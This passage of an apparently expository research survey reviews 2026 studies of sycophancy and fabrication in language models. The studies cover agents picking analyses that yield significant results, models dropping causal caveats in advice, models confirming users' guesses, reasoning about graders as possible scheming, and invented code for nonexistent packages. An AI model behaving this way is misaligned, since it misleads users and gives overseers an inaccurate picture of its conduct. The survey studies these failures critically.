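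The agents ran the analyses that produced these significant results, so the results are not fabrications in the strict sense. The request also called for a finding without specifying which one, so the agents' behaviour is closer to answer fit than to directional fit. An honest answer would often have been that the data contained nothing compelling.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to measure how much the results influenced an agent's choice of analysis. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun it on random portions of the data and calculate

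λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it picks it overall)

If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance of seeing a p-value this small, given that the agent picked this analysis, is λ times the reported p-value. With a λ of 2, a reported p of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the usual threshold.

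The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. Given figures from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it picked its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, which suggests that an agent's account of its own restraint is a poor guide to its behaviour.

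Such findings may not hold for later models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, looked for prompts and settings that made one model support a false conclusion, then tried them on the next model released. In a task where models judged whether old peer reviews were AI-generated, the false result failed to carry over 73.9% of the time. The figure was 72.7% in a second task, about which of two days' meals had fewer calories, but it is less informative because a setting counted as successful there if it reached 53% on 100 items when the truth was 50%, which would happen by luck about three times in ten. Results for one model are therefore better evidence that an effect can occur than of how common it will be in the next release.

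### Advice that drops the caveats

Users can reveal which answer they would welcome without stating a hope, by asking for something to act on. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios in which a correlation did not establish a cause. In one, a firm's report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, but the firm had also improved its workflow. The models received each scenario ten times with a request to examine it academically and ten times with a request for management advice. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as the improved workflow.

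Between 92 and 100% of the academic replies were cautious, depending on the model, compared with 7 to 18% of the advisory ones. Almost all the cautious advice came from the one scenario in which the user asked how to judge the case. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or a way to justify one, only one of 200 replies was cautious. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, without pointing out a specific flaw, between 71 and 100% of the incautious replies became cautious.

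The models could evidently identify the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing caveats. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which also deals with language models as analysts, draws a similar distinction between an analyst's ability to find the truth and the pressures that lead a capable analyst away from it. But Okumura's academic prompt asked for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", which is almost exactly what the scoring rewards and what the later reminder repeats. Without a plain request to explain the data for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the request for advice and how much from the academic prompt's reminder about causes. No prompt asked for advice against adopting AI either, so the models may have been favouring action of any kind.

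### A tool that promises relief

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested a kind of report that is hard to check. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their own distress from 1 to 7. Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs and does not assume that the models felt anything.

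Some runs included a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool did nothing for the task, and no run succeeded, yet the average rating fell by 1.17 points immediately after a model used it. The drops ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings fell less, or not at all, after a neutral status check. This comparison matters because models choose when to use a tool, and a rating that happens to be high will often fall by itself.

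The tool's description and the message it returned both suggested relief. When the message was neutral, the soothing description still lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average. Szeider also told the models to treat soothing language as cosmetic and to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded. The drop persisted in Gemini and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

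Demand characteristics are one explanation, since the description makes clear what a user of the tool should report. Words such as "baseline" could also have anchored the ratings, although the returned message contained such words too and mattered less in two of the models. A model that has just chosen a tool for relieving strain might also report relief to stay consistent with that choice. Szeider also suggests a kind of placebo effect, in which the description might change the model's internal processing and the report would accurately describe the result. Testing a tool described as *increasing* strain would show whether the ratings follow the description in both directions, but it wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

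### Guessing what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to behave like Orne's good subjects even if nobody intends it to. Models have read about reward models, safety tests and scoring rubrics, and no rubric captures a task perfectly. If a grader rewards a confident tone as well as a correct answer, a model that works this out will score higher than one that simply does the task, and training will reinforce guessing at what the grader rewards. In an experimental model tested by Apollo Research and OpenAI, explicit reasoning about evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of runs during training that was meant only to improve its capabilities. The model may instead have been scheming, which here means behaving well under observation to protect an aim of its own, or it may have been following instructions and contextual cues as usual. A hidden aim should continue to influence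 behaviour when there is no sign of a test, whereas a habit of guessing at what the grader rewards should fade. Reading the model's reasoning won't settle the matter, because OpenAI warns that a model can act on beliefs about the grader without stating them, although it reports that several frontier models do reason about the grader's preferences without special prompting. A more direct method is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether this could measure sycophancy, and the reply was that the technique should work for other dispositions too. It would amount to a demand treatment that tells the model what the grader rewards instead of what the user hopes for.

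### Evidence made to fit a hypothesis

For the person asking, it matters whether invented evidence is wrong at random or wrong in the direction of what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse this with a user who reasons perfectly but trusts the chatbot too much. The user has some initial evidence d₀, picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to how probable it seems, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new piece of evidence d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

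p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot draws d₁ from the world, so a user who receives enough evidence will approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from p(d | h*), which means that it supplies whatever evidence would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the evidence they might receive, the result is

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

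On average, users learn nothing. If they think a hypothesis is 70% likely, they pick it 70% of the time, so the chatbot's evidence matches the proportions they already expected. But a user who sticks with one hypothesis keeps seeing evidence for it and becomes more and more certain.

A small example shows how this compares with random error. Suppose that 70% of trials favour a supplement if it works and 30% do if it doesn't, and that this supplement doesn't work. A user who is undecided but guesses that it works receives ten trials and believes they are all real. Each favourable trial multiplies the user's odds that it works by 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3.

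| Where the ten trials come from | Typical number favourable | Typical belief that it works | Chance of ending up at least 96% sure that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real research | 3 | 3% | 1% |
| Invented at random, half favourable | 5 | 50% | 17% |
| Invented to fit the user's guess | 7 | 97% | 65% |

Random inventions can, by chance, make a trusting user confident of something false. Inventions that fit the user's guess do so nearly four times as often when the guess is wrong. When the user correctly guesses that the supplement doesn't work, these inventions push them toward the truth, but without giving them any real evidence for it. If half of users guess each way, about 33% end up confidently wrong, roughly twice as many as with random inventions.

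Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by giving 557 people a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to discover the rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants more sequences, and they stated their current guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

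| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the ordinary chatbot, and the random sequences made them much less confident. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence is far too large to be. More people dropped out before giving a final rating with random sequences (16%) than with confirming ones (2%), which may have affected the comparison somewhat.

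Every sequence the confirming chatbot was told to give obeyed the true rule, so it misled people only through its choice of examples. A chatbot that can also make up examples could confirm a guess that no real evidence supports.

The ordinary chatbot's results closely matched those of the confirming one, but that doesn't prove it was choosing sequences to suit each participant. After 2, 4, 6, the most obvious next example is 8, 10, 12, whatever the participant has guessed. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible causes, including preference training, a tendency to read a request for help as a request for confirmation, and a tendency to keep the conversation coherent, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. Their analysis also depends on the user not knowing how the chatbot picks its evidence. A user who knew that the examples were based on their own guess would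 have no reason to become more confident in it.

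## Telling deference from uncertainty

A chatbot that switches to an answer the user suggests may be deferring to the user, or it may not have had a settled answer in the first place. Similarly, when a model invents a trial of a supplement it has no information about, it is unclear whether the invention reflects deference or uncertainty.

### Measuring how settled an answer is

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, try to separate the two causes with a test called MUSE. They first measure a model's epistemic uncertainty, its lack of a settled answer, by asking it the same multiple-choice question many times and checking how much its answers vary. The questions cover medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. Six open models answered each question 100 times. To save money, they asked GPT-5.4 only 300 questions per subject, 50 times each.

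They summarise the variation as entropy, measured in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of replies that chose option a, and the sum runs over all the options. If the replies split evenly between two options, H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If every reply chose the same option, H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0. An even split among four options gives H = 2.

In the second stage, the model chooses among the correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers then offer another wrong option, and the model makes a final decision between that option and its original choice. These are the percentages of cases in which the models switched:

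| Subject | Average of seven models, replies unanimous | Average of seven models, replies varied | GPT-5.4, replies unanimous | GPT-5.4, replies varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |
| Treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |

On average, models switched more often when their earlier replies had varied, but the size of the difference depends a lot on the model and subject. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its earlier replies had agreed and 77.2% of the time when they had varied, which raises the average a good deal. Olmo 3.1 32B showed no increase in business. GPT-5.4's replies varied on only about 10% of the economics questions, so its switch rate of 21.9% for those questions is based on only about 30 of them.

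Guo and colleagues call switching after unanimous replies "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. They call other switching "uncertainty-driven conformity" and attribute it to gaps in what the model knows. Social psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between normative influence, where people go along with others to be accepted, and informational influence, where they go along because others may know better. Guo and colleagues argue that tests that ignore uncertainty overstate sycophancy. By their own figures, the overstatement is small. Counting every question raises the switch rate from 10.1% to 12.6% in economics and from 29.0% to 31.3% in diagnosis.

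### Problems with the split

Unanimous replies don't prove that a model is certain. Suppose a model's favourite answer is about 150 times as likely as its only rival. All 100 replies will then agree about half the time. If the favourite is more than three million times as likely, they will practically always agree. A suggestion that multiplies the rival's odds by 400 would reverse the first preference but not the second, yet MUSE treats both answers as absolutely certain when the replies are unanimous. Some of the "pure sycophancy" may therefore come from answers the models were less sure of. But a single differing reply in 100 moves a question into the uncertain group.

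It is also doubtful that models would switch equally often whatever their uncertainty if preference training were the only cause of switching, as Guo and colleagues reason. The earlier calculation of how a reward tilts a model's output implies the opposite, because the same tilt changes the probability of an evenly balanced answer much more than that of a lopsided one. Yao and colleagues observed something similar when they put "I think the answer is" and a wrong option before a question. Within each model, the shift in log-odds varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the answers' leads varied much more. The models therefore changed mostly the loosely held answers, although the sentence influenced the firm ones too. A constant pull toward the user would produce the same pattern that MUSE attributes to ignorance.

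The models may not have been deferring to anyone. In the main experiment the prompt is only "Consider this alternative option", with no sign that the user believes the option is right or wants it to be. A model might switch because it infers, as a person taking an exam might, that an option added halfway through was there for a reason. Or it might switch to an option it would have chosen at first, had it been available. A control condition that lists all five options from the start would show how often models choose the new option without being prompted to reconsider.

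This problem is worst in the plausibility experiment. Guo and colleagues found that models switched more often when the new option was plausible, and they measured plausibility by how often the model had chosen that wrong answer when all ten of the question's original options were available. The most plausible suggestion was therefore the wrong answer the model chose most often. If the model also chose it more often than the correct answer, leaving it out of the first round and then offering it would produce a switch without any deference.

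Another experiment compared the neutral wording with "I believe the correct answer is" and with a statement that the attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested the option. Models generally switched more as the claimed authority increased. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, authority mainly raised the switch rate after unanimous replies, whereas in GPT-5.4 it mainly made switching rise faster with uncertainty. Guo and colleagues see this as partly a weakness introduced by preference training. But a panel of economists is better evidence about economics than an anonymous user, so a sensible reader would also give it more weight. Agreeing with the experts also does little to please the user, since the user is someone else.

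Guo and colleagues tested no base models, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot isolate the effect of later training. Yao and colleagues partly address this. They found that base models rarely gave in when a user simply objected to their answer, and that models with further training gave in more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

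When the user named an alternative answer instead, the base version of Llama 3.1 changed its answer on about half of the questions it had answered correctly, regardless of how firmly it held the answer. Under MUSE's definition, much of this switching would count as pure sycophancy, although the model has had no preference training. Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers. Among the trained models, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers and Qwen 2.5 about a quarter.

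MUSE also does not test fabrication directly, because the model has to choose between two options that the researchers supply and can neither say "I don't know" nor make anything up. Guo and colleagues suggest that the method would work for any question with a set of possible answers, and it could be adapted for invented trials. Researchers could ask about a supplement 100 times, sort the replies into favourable trials, unfavourable trials and abstentions, and see how the proportions change when the user expresses a hope. The entropy of the first 100 replies would indicate how much room there was for the hope to change them. Researchers would still need to keep the wording constant, since a model with no information about a quantity may repeat a number from the prompt, as gpt-oss-120B did with invented commodities.

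### A user's belief and a user's wish

A user's belief that something is true is at least weak evidence for it, whereas a wish that it were true is almost none. Most experiments on sycophancy tell the model what the user believes, so it is hard to say whether a model that agrees is pleasing the user or treating the belief as evidence.

When Atwell and colleagues made the comparison they had proposed, the user's belief influenced models significantly more than the same belief held by a third party. The claim's content is unlikely to explain the difference, though a model could reasonably give more weight to users' beliefs about their own affairs, since users know more about those than a stranger does.

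A model that ignores its user may also be ignoring good evidence. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. When a credible source made the same suggestions, Opus 5 adopted them 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it hardly distinguished between the user and the credible source. Instructions not to be sycophantic also made models less willing to follow both users and reliable sources.

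*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measures how much weight models give to other people's opinions when the prompt states how reliable those opinions are. Nine models had to choose between two equally likely verdicts, such as acquittal and conviction. Each received one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. A rational agent would add up the log-odds of each piece of evidence, giving each a weight of 1. In the legal task, where the stated accuracy was 55%, the models gave advisers a weight of 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. In the medical and investment tasks, where it was 67% and 70%, the advisers' weights were 0.66 and 0.71. The paper concludes that high uncertainty pushes models toward something like normative influence.

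The weights look less dramatic when converted back into accuracies:

| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Accuracy implied by the weight on advisers | Accuracy implied by the weight on the model's own clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 58% | 54% |
| Medical | 67% | 61% | 60% |
| Investment | 70% | 65% | 67% |

The models treated advisers as if they were right about 60% of the time in all three tasks, adjusting too little for the stated accuracy. That alone would make them overweight poor advisers and underweight good ones, even without social pressure. They trusted advisers a little more than their own clue in the legal task, but each level of accuracy went with a different subject, so the subject might explain the difference. They also gave human and AI advisers almost the same weight, which one wouldn't expect if they were seeking people's acceptance.

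Fewer experiments have tested wishes. Yao and colleagues tested sentences in which the user hopes for a particular answer, along with a control in which the user says that they drew an option out of a hat. The control matters because merely mentioning an option makes the model more likely to choose it. A random draw names an option without giving any information about it, so if a wish had more influence than a random draw, that would be good evidence of accommodation. However, the comparisons that Yao and colleagues analyse in most detail are between different claims and speakers, and none of them compares a wish with a belief or a random draw.

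*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a question with no right answer. A model votes on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. Its instructions say that it privately prefers one fruit and that the colleagues it has consulted prefer the other. The colleagues know nothing special about the room, so their preferences give the model no evidence about which fruit to choose. Four of the six models voted with the colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but conformed much more when the vote would also count in its performance review.

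These results seem to conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, who found that it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. But they told the models that scores depended only on factual correctness, so the models had little to gain by pleasing anyone. In the fruit vote, the model had no correct answer to weigh against approval, and it gave up a preference that the prompt had assigned to it a few lines earlier. An invented trial falls somewhere between the two. There is a fact about whether the supplement works, but a model that doesn't know it can't weigh it against pleasing the user. The fruit vote is still only suggestive, because mentioning public voting and performance reviews may cue the model to act like a conforming employee.

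### Asking and asserting

Users often reveal what they believe by how they phrase a message. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten assertions, including a plain statement ("Al dente pasta is preferable"), a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement.

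Questions scored close to zero, and assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on average, or about 3.6 points out of 15. The gap is partly built into the scale, since a question gives the model no opinion to agree with or praise. The differences among assertions are more informative. Convictions scored slightly higher than beliefs, and beliefs much higher than plain statements. Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy grows with the user's certainty, but a plain "X is better" is hardly less certain than "I believe that X is better". The large increase came from presenting the claim as somebody's opinion, which suggests that the models were reacting to the fact that a person held the view at least as much as to how strongly they held it.

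The researchers also compared "I believe" with "the user believes". The first-person version scored higher, even though both phrases describe the same person's belief and so are equally good evidence. The difference was small, and "the user believes" is an odd thing for a user to write.

Turning assertions back into questions reduced the scores more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The largest reduction came when one model rewrote the message and another answered it. That isn't surprising, because the answering model never saw what the user thought. More interestingly, the scores also fell when a single model did both steps with the original assertion still in view.

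A summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises users to ask whether something is true rather than say they believe it. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but we don't yet know whether it reduces fabrication. The study's prompts had no factually correct answers, and its scores measure the manner of a reply more than its accuracy. A model asked whether a supplement improves sleep could still invent a trial, even if it isn't flattering the user.

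A request can also set the direction of an answer, whatever the user believes or hopes. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models try to prove false mathematical statements when asked to. A model might do so because it mistakes the statement for a true one, so the researchers also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite statements. It tried to in 97.7% of cases. The request evidently determined which statement it tried to prove, much as a request for studies "showing that it improves sleep" determines the result of an invented trial.

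### When pleasing the user costs someone else

In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) offset the evidence in a user's belief with an equal and opposite belief from a friend. The user describes a bet with the friend about a factual question, says what each of them claimed and asks who wins. Neither has any stated expertise, so the user's opinion can't justify a model's leaning toward the user. The bet also means that wrongly siding with the user makes the friend lose unfairly.

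They used 100 questions about common misconceptions, with the user right in half of the prompts and wrong in the other half. They also varied whose claim came first and repeated each prompt 50 times. Averaged over the two orders, the models made these errors:

| Model | Gave the friend the win when the user was right | Gave the user the win when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 18% |
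| GPT-4o | 15% | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17% | 3% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. Ben Natan and Tsur report that all four biases are statistically significant. But they ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes the replies to a repeated prompt nearly identical, so the 50 repetitions add little information. If each question is counted only once, GPT-4o's gap could easily be due to chance, while Claude's and Gemini's are probably real.

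The bias against the user disappeared when there was no bet and the user just asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" Ben Natan and Tsur call the bias "moral remorse" and speculate that human raters had rewarded fairness to third parties. They don't test this, and a simpler possible explanation is that the models had learned from stories and puzzles in which the narrator turns out to be wrong. Either way, a single tendency to agree with the user can't explain results that reverse when somebody else stands to lose. Requests for invented evidence rarely mention anyone who would lose by it, so the questions without a bet are probably the better guide to them.

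All four models were also more likely to side with the user when the user's claim came last, by about 11 percentage points for Gemini. A test that always put the user's opinion at the end of the prompt would have counted this order effect as sycophancy.

### Wrong answers despite the right facts

Some errors come from learned associations rather than from ignorance or deference. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity, with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model may still choose Einstein because his name and the theory so often occur together in its training text.

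Across 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, each in one of its two reasoning settings. Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about the decisive fact for each scientist. Depending on the model and setting, 36 to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both of these questions correctly. Errors were still more likely when the model didn't know both facts. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting, for example, chose the wrong scientist 37% of the time in those cases, compared with 6% when it knew both. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors.

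Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in training text and override the fact that should decide the question. They can't see the companies' training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which doesn't fit a general preference for famous names. The associations would have to be more specific, such as between a person and a prize or a field.

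These errors also make entropy a less reliable sign of a model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. With a small Llama model, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and MUSE would have classed many such answers as certain.

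Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended fabrication from their conclusions, but a similar error could lead a model to invent a favourable trial. The model might have learned that research on a supplement found no benefit, yet still describe a successful trial because its training data so often links supplements with success.

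## Requests for things that do not exist

When a user asks about something that doesn't exist, any specific answer is a fabrication, so researchers can use these requests to measure answer fit without finding out what the model had learned about the subject. For example, if they make up a supplement and ask for the recommended dose, the right reply is that the model knows of no such supplement, and any figure it gives is fabricated.

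There are four main kinds:

- A false premise: the question takes something untrue for granted, such as how many eyes the sun has.
- A made-up entity: the question is about a term, event or product that the researchers invented.
- A missing input: the user asks for a summary of a file without attaching it, or for the output of a program that the model has no means of running.
- An impossible task: the user asks for something that nobody could make, such as a program that shrinks every file without losing information.

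The question about the sun comes from the 2023 paper that introduced FalseQA, a collection of 2,365 questions with false premises. In the paper's experiments, models of the time often had the knowledge to reject such questions and could learn to use it from a few hundred examples.

Models of similar size differ widely in how often they reject false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model running on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. The rates for three comparable small models were about 26% (Gemma), 13% (Llama) and 7% (Ministral). The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of ordinary questions. Small models can evidently learn to reject false premises, so the difference probably comes from how developers train them.

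### Programs that nobody can write

For *Refusing the Impossible*, the most detailed test of impossible tasks, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy and 91 similar ones that a programmer could. They gave each request once to each of 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies using a note explaining why each request was impossible. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

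The impossible requests fall into three families. The first contradict a theorem or themselves, such as a request for a way to count the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. The second name something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a package (ready-made code that programmers download). The third family includes misspelled package names, packages requested in the wrong programming language, and altered versions of classic problems.

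Overall, the models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests. These are the percentages of impossible requests that led to inventions, by model size:

| Kind of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
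|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84 | 49 | 32 |
| Plausible but nonexistent | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| JavaScript (npm) and Rust packages only | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Misspellings, wrong languages and twists | 34 | 10 | 13 |
| All requests | 77 | 51 | 40 |

Larger models were much better at recognising requests that theory rules out, but only somewhat better at recognising that nobody had published a package. The researchers ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may explain part of the difference. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, invented something for all 22 requests involving nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B had the same overall failure rate, 46%. Rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. About five percentage points of MiniMax-M3's rate come from replies that ran out of room before reaching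 an answer, which are failures but hardly fabrications.

The models treated a misspelled package name as real 14% of the time and a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package as real 94% of the time. When a user with a deadline asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", which doesn't exist, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave installation instructions, a set of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under the made-up name.

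A user who names a package gives the model some reason to think it exists, especially since new packages appear after training ends. That might justify taking the user's word for the package, but not making up its options. A model that treated the user's words only as evidence could reply that it didn't know the package and couldn't describe how to use it.

In 19% of the inventions, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain all the inventions either. This happened in 29% of the inventions by the three models that invented least, but only 4% of those by CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, which invented most. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. The figures are approximate because the judge and the human labels agreed on only 67% of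 these finer classifications.

### Routine work, deadlines and questions

Dasu and colleagues also put each request into one of ten standard wordings:

| Wording | Requests | Invented (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 23 | 64 | 52–76 |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 26 | 63 | 51–75 |
| "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 31 | 61 | 51–70 |
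| A bare instruction | 30 | 58 | 48–68 |
| "My tech lead asked me to …" | 29 | 56 | 47–65 |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 24 | 52 | 42–62 |
| "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 24 | 50 | 38–62 |
| "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 21 | 49 | 38–60 |
| "Quick question, how do I …?" | 30 | 44 | 33–54 |
| "I'm learning [the language] and want to …" | 32 | 43 | 32–53 |

Models invented code slightly less often when the request mentioned a deadline or said a senior colleague had asked for the work than when it was a bare instruction. If they invented code out of eagerness to help a user under pressure, they should have done so more often in those cases. They invented code most often when the wording made the task sound like settled, routine work. A request to document a package implies that the team already uses it, while a deadline only gives a reason to hurry, so an implied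 fact may affect models more than social pressure does.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The rate was 63% for the two routine wordings combined and 54% for the deadline and tech lead wordings combined, a gap of nine points with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the gap could also reflect differences between the requests. The tech lead's request also implies that somebody believes the package exists, so it doesn't test social pressure alone.

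The difference between routine work and questions is better supported. The invention rate was 21 points higher for the documentation wording than for the casual question and the learner's request combined, with an interval from 8 to 34 points. The order of the wordings stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for differences between the 24 subcategories of request. But the bare instruction had a rate of 58%, so most of the gap may come from questions lowering the rate, possibly because "you can't" is a natural answer to "how do I?", while an instruction to write code calls for code. Dubois and colleagues similarly found less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they made assertions. Giving each model all 270 requests in all ten wordings would separate the effect of the wording from that of the request.

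### Asking whether something exists

A more direct way to study an implied fact is to ask about the same invented thing with and without assuming that it exists. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that didn't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some of their questions asked whether the thing existed, and others took its existence for granted. In the table are the percentages of replies that failed to abstain, for a sample of about 1,000 made-up terms:

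| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 42% of the time when asked what a term meant, but only 6% of the time when asked whether it existed. So it explained at least 35% of the terms even though it would not have confirmed that they existed if asked directly. The gap was even larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

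However, asking "Does it exist?" hints that the thing may not, so a "no" doesn't prove that the model had a settled belief. Questions that assume something exists don't always increase invention either. Llama abstained more reliably when asked for a date than when asked whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning leave more room for plausible answers than questions about dates. Some of the invented terms have a fairly obvious meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" would be a skin inflammation connected with the drug levamisole, and a model that says so has interpreted the words sensibly, even if its reply is scored as a hallucination.

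It is also unclear how well these results apply to real but obscure things, such as a little-studied supplement. Across models and types of question, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.78 between abstention on made-up concepts and on rare real ones, compared with 0.31 for common ones. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates for invented artworks and papers as for little-known real ones, and found that models abstained more on the invented ones. These findings are compatible because two rates can rise and fall together while one stays higher. *HalluHard* suggests that training text contains a little information about obscure things but usually none about invented ones. If so, tests with nonexistent supplements may understate how often models invent details about obscure real ones.

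### False premises and missing inputs in system cards

Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, also presents each false premise both ways, as a direct question and as something the user takes for granted. It counts the model as honest only if it rejects the premise in both cases. Mythos 5 came second to Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 80.0% according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card. The other 20% includes any premises that the model accepted even when asked directly, which may be gaps in its knowledge rather than cases where it went along with a premise it knew to be false.

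Anthropic also uses 500 prompts that ask for a tool the model doesn't have, such as a way to run code, and 500 that refer to something missing. Mythos Preview invented something in 15.2% of the tool prompts and 6.2% of the others. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often models invent things in ordinary use. To make the tool prompts difficult, Anthropic chose ones on which Claude Opus 4.6 had invented an answer, which also makes the comparison unfair to Opus 4.6.

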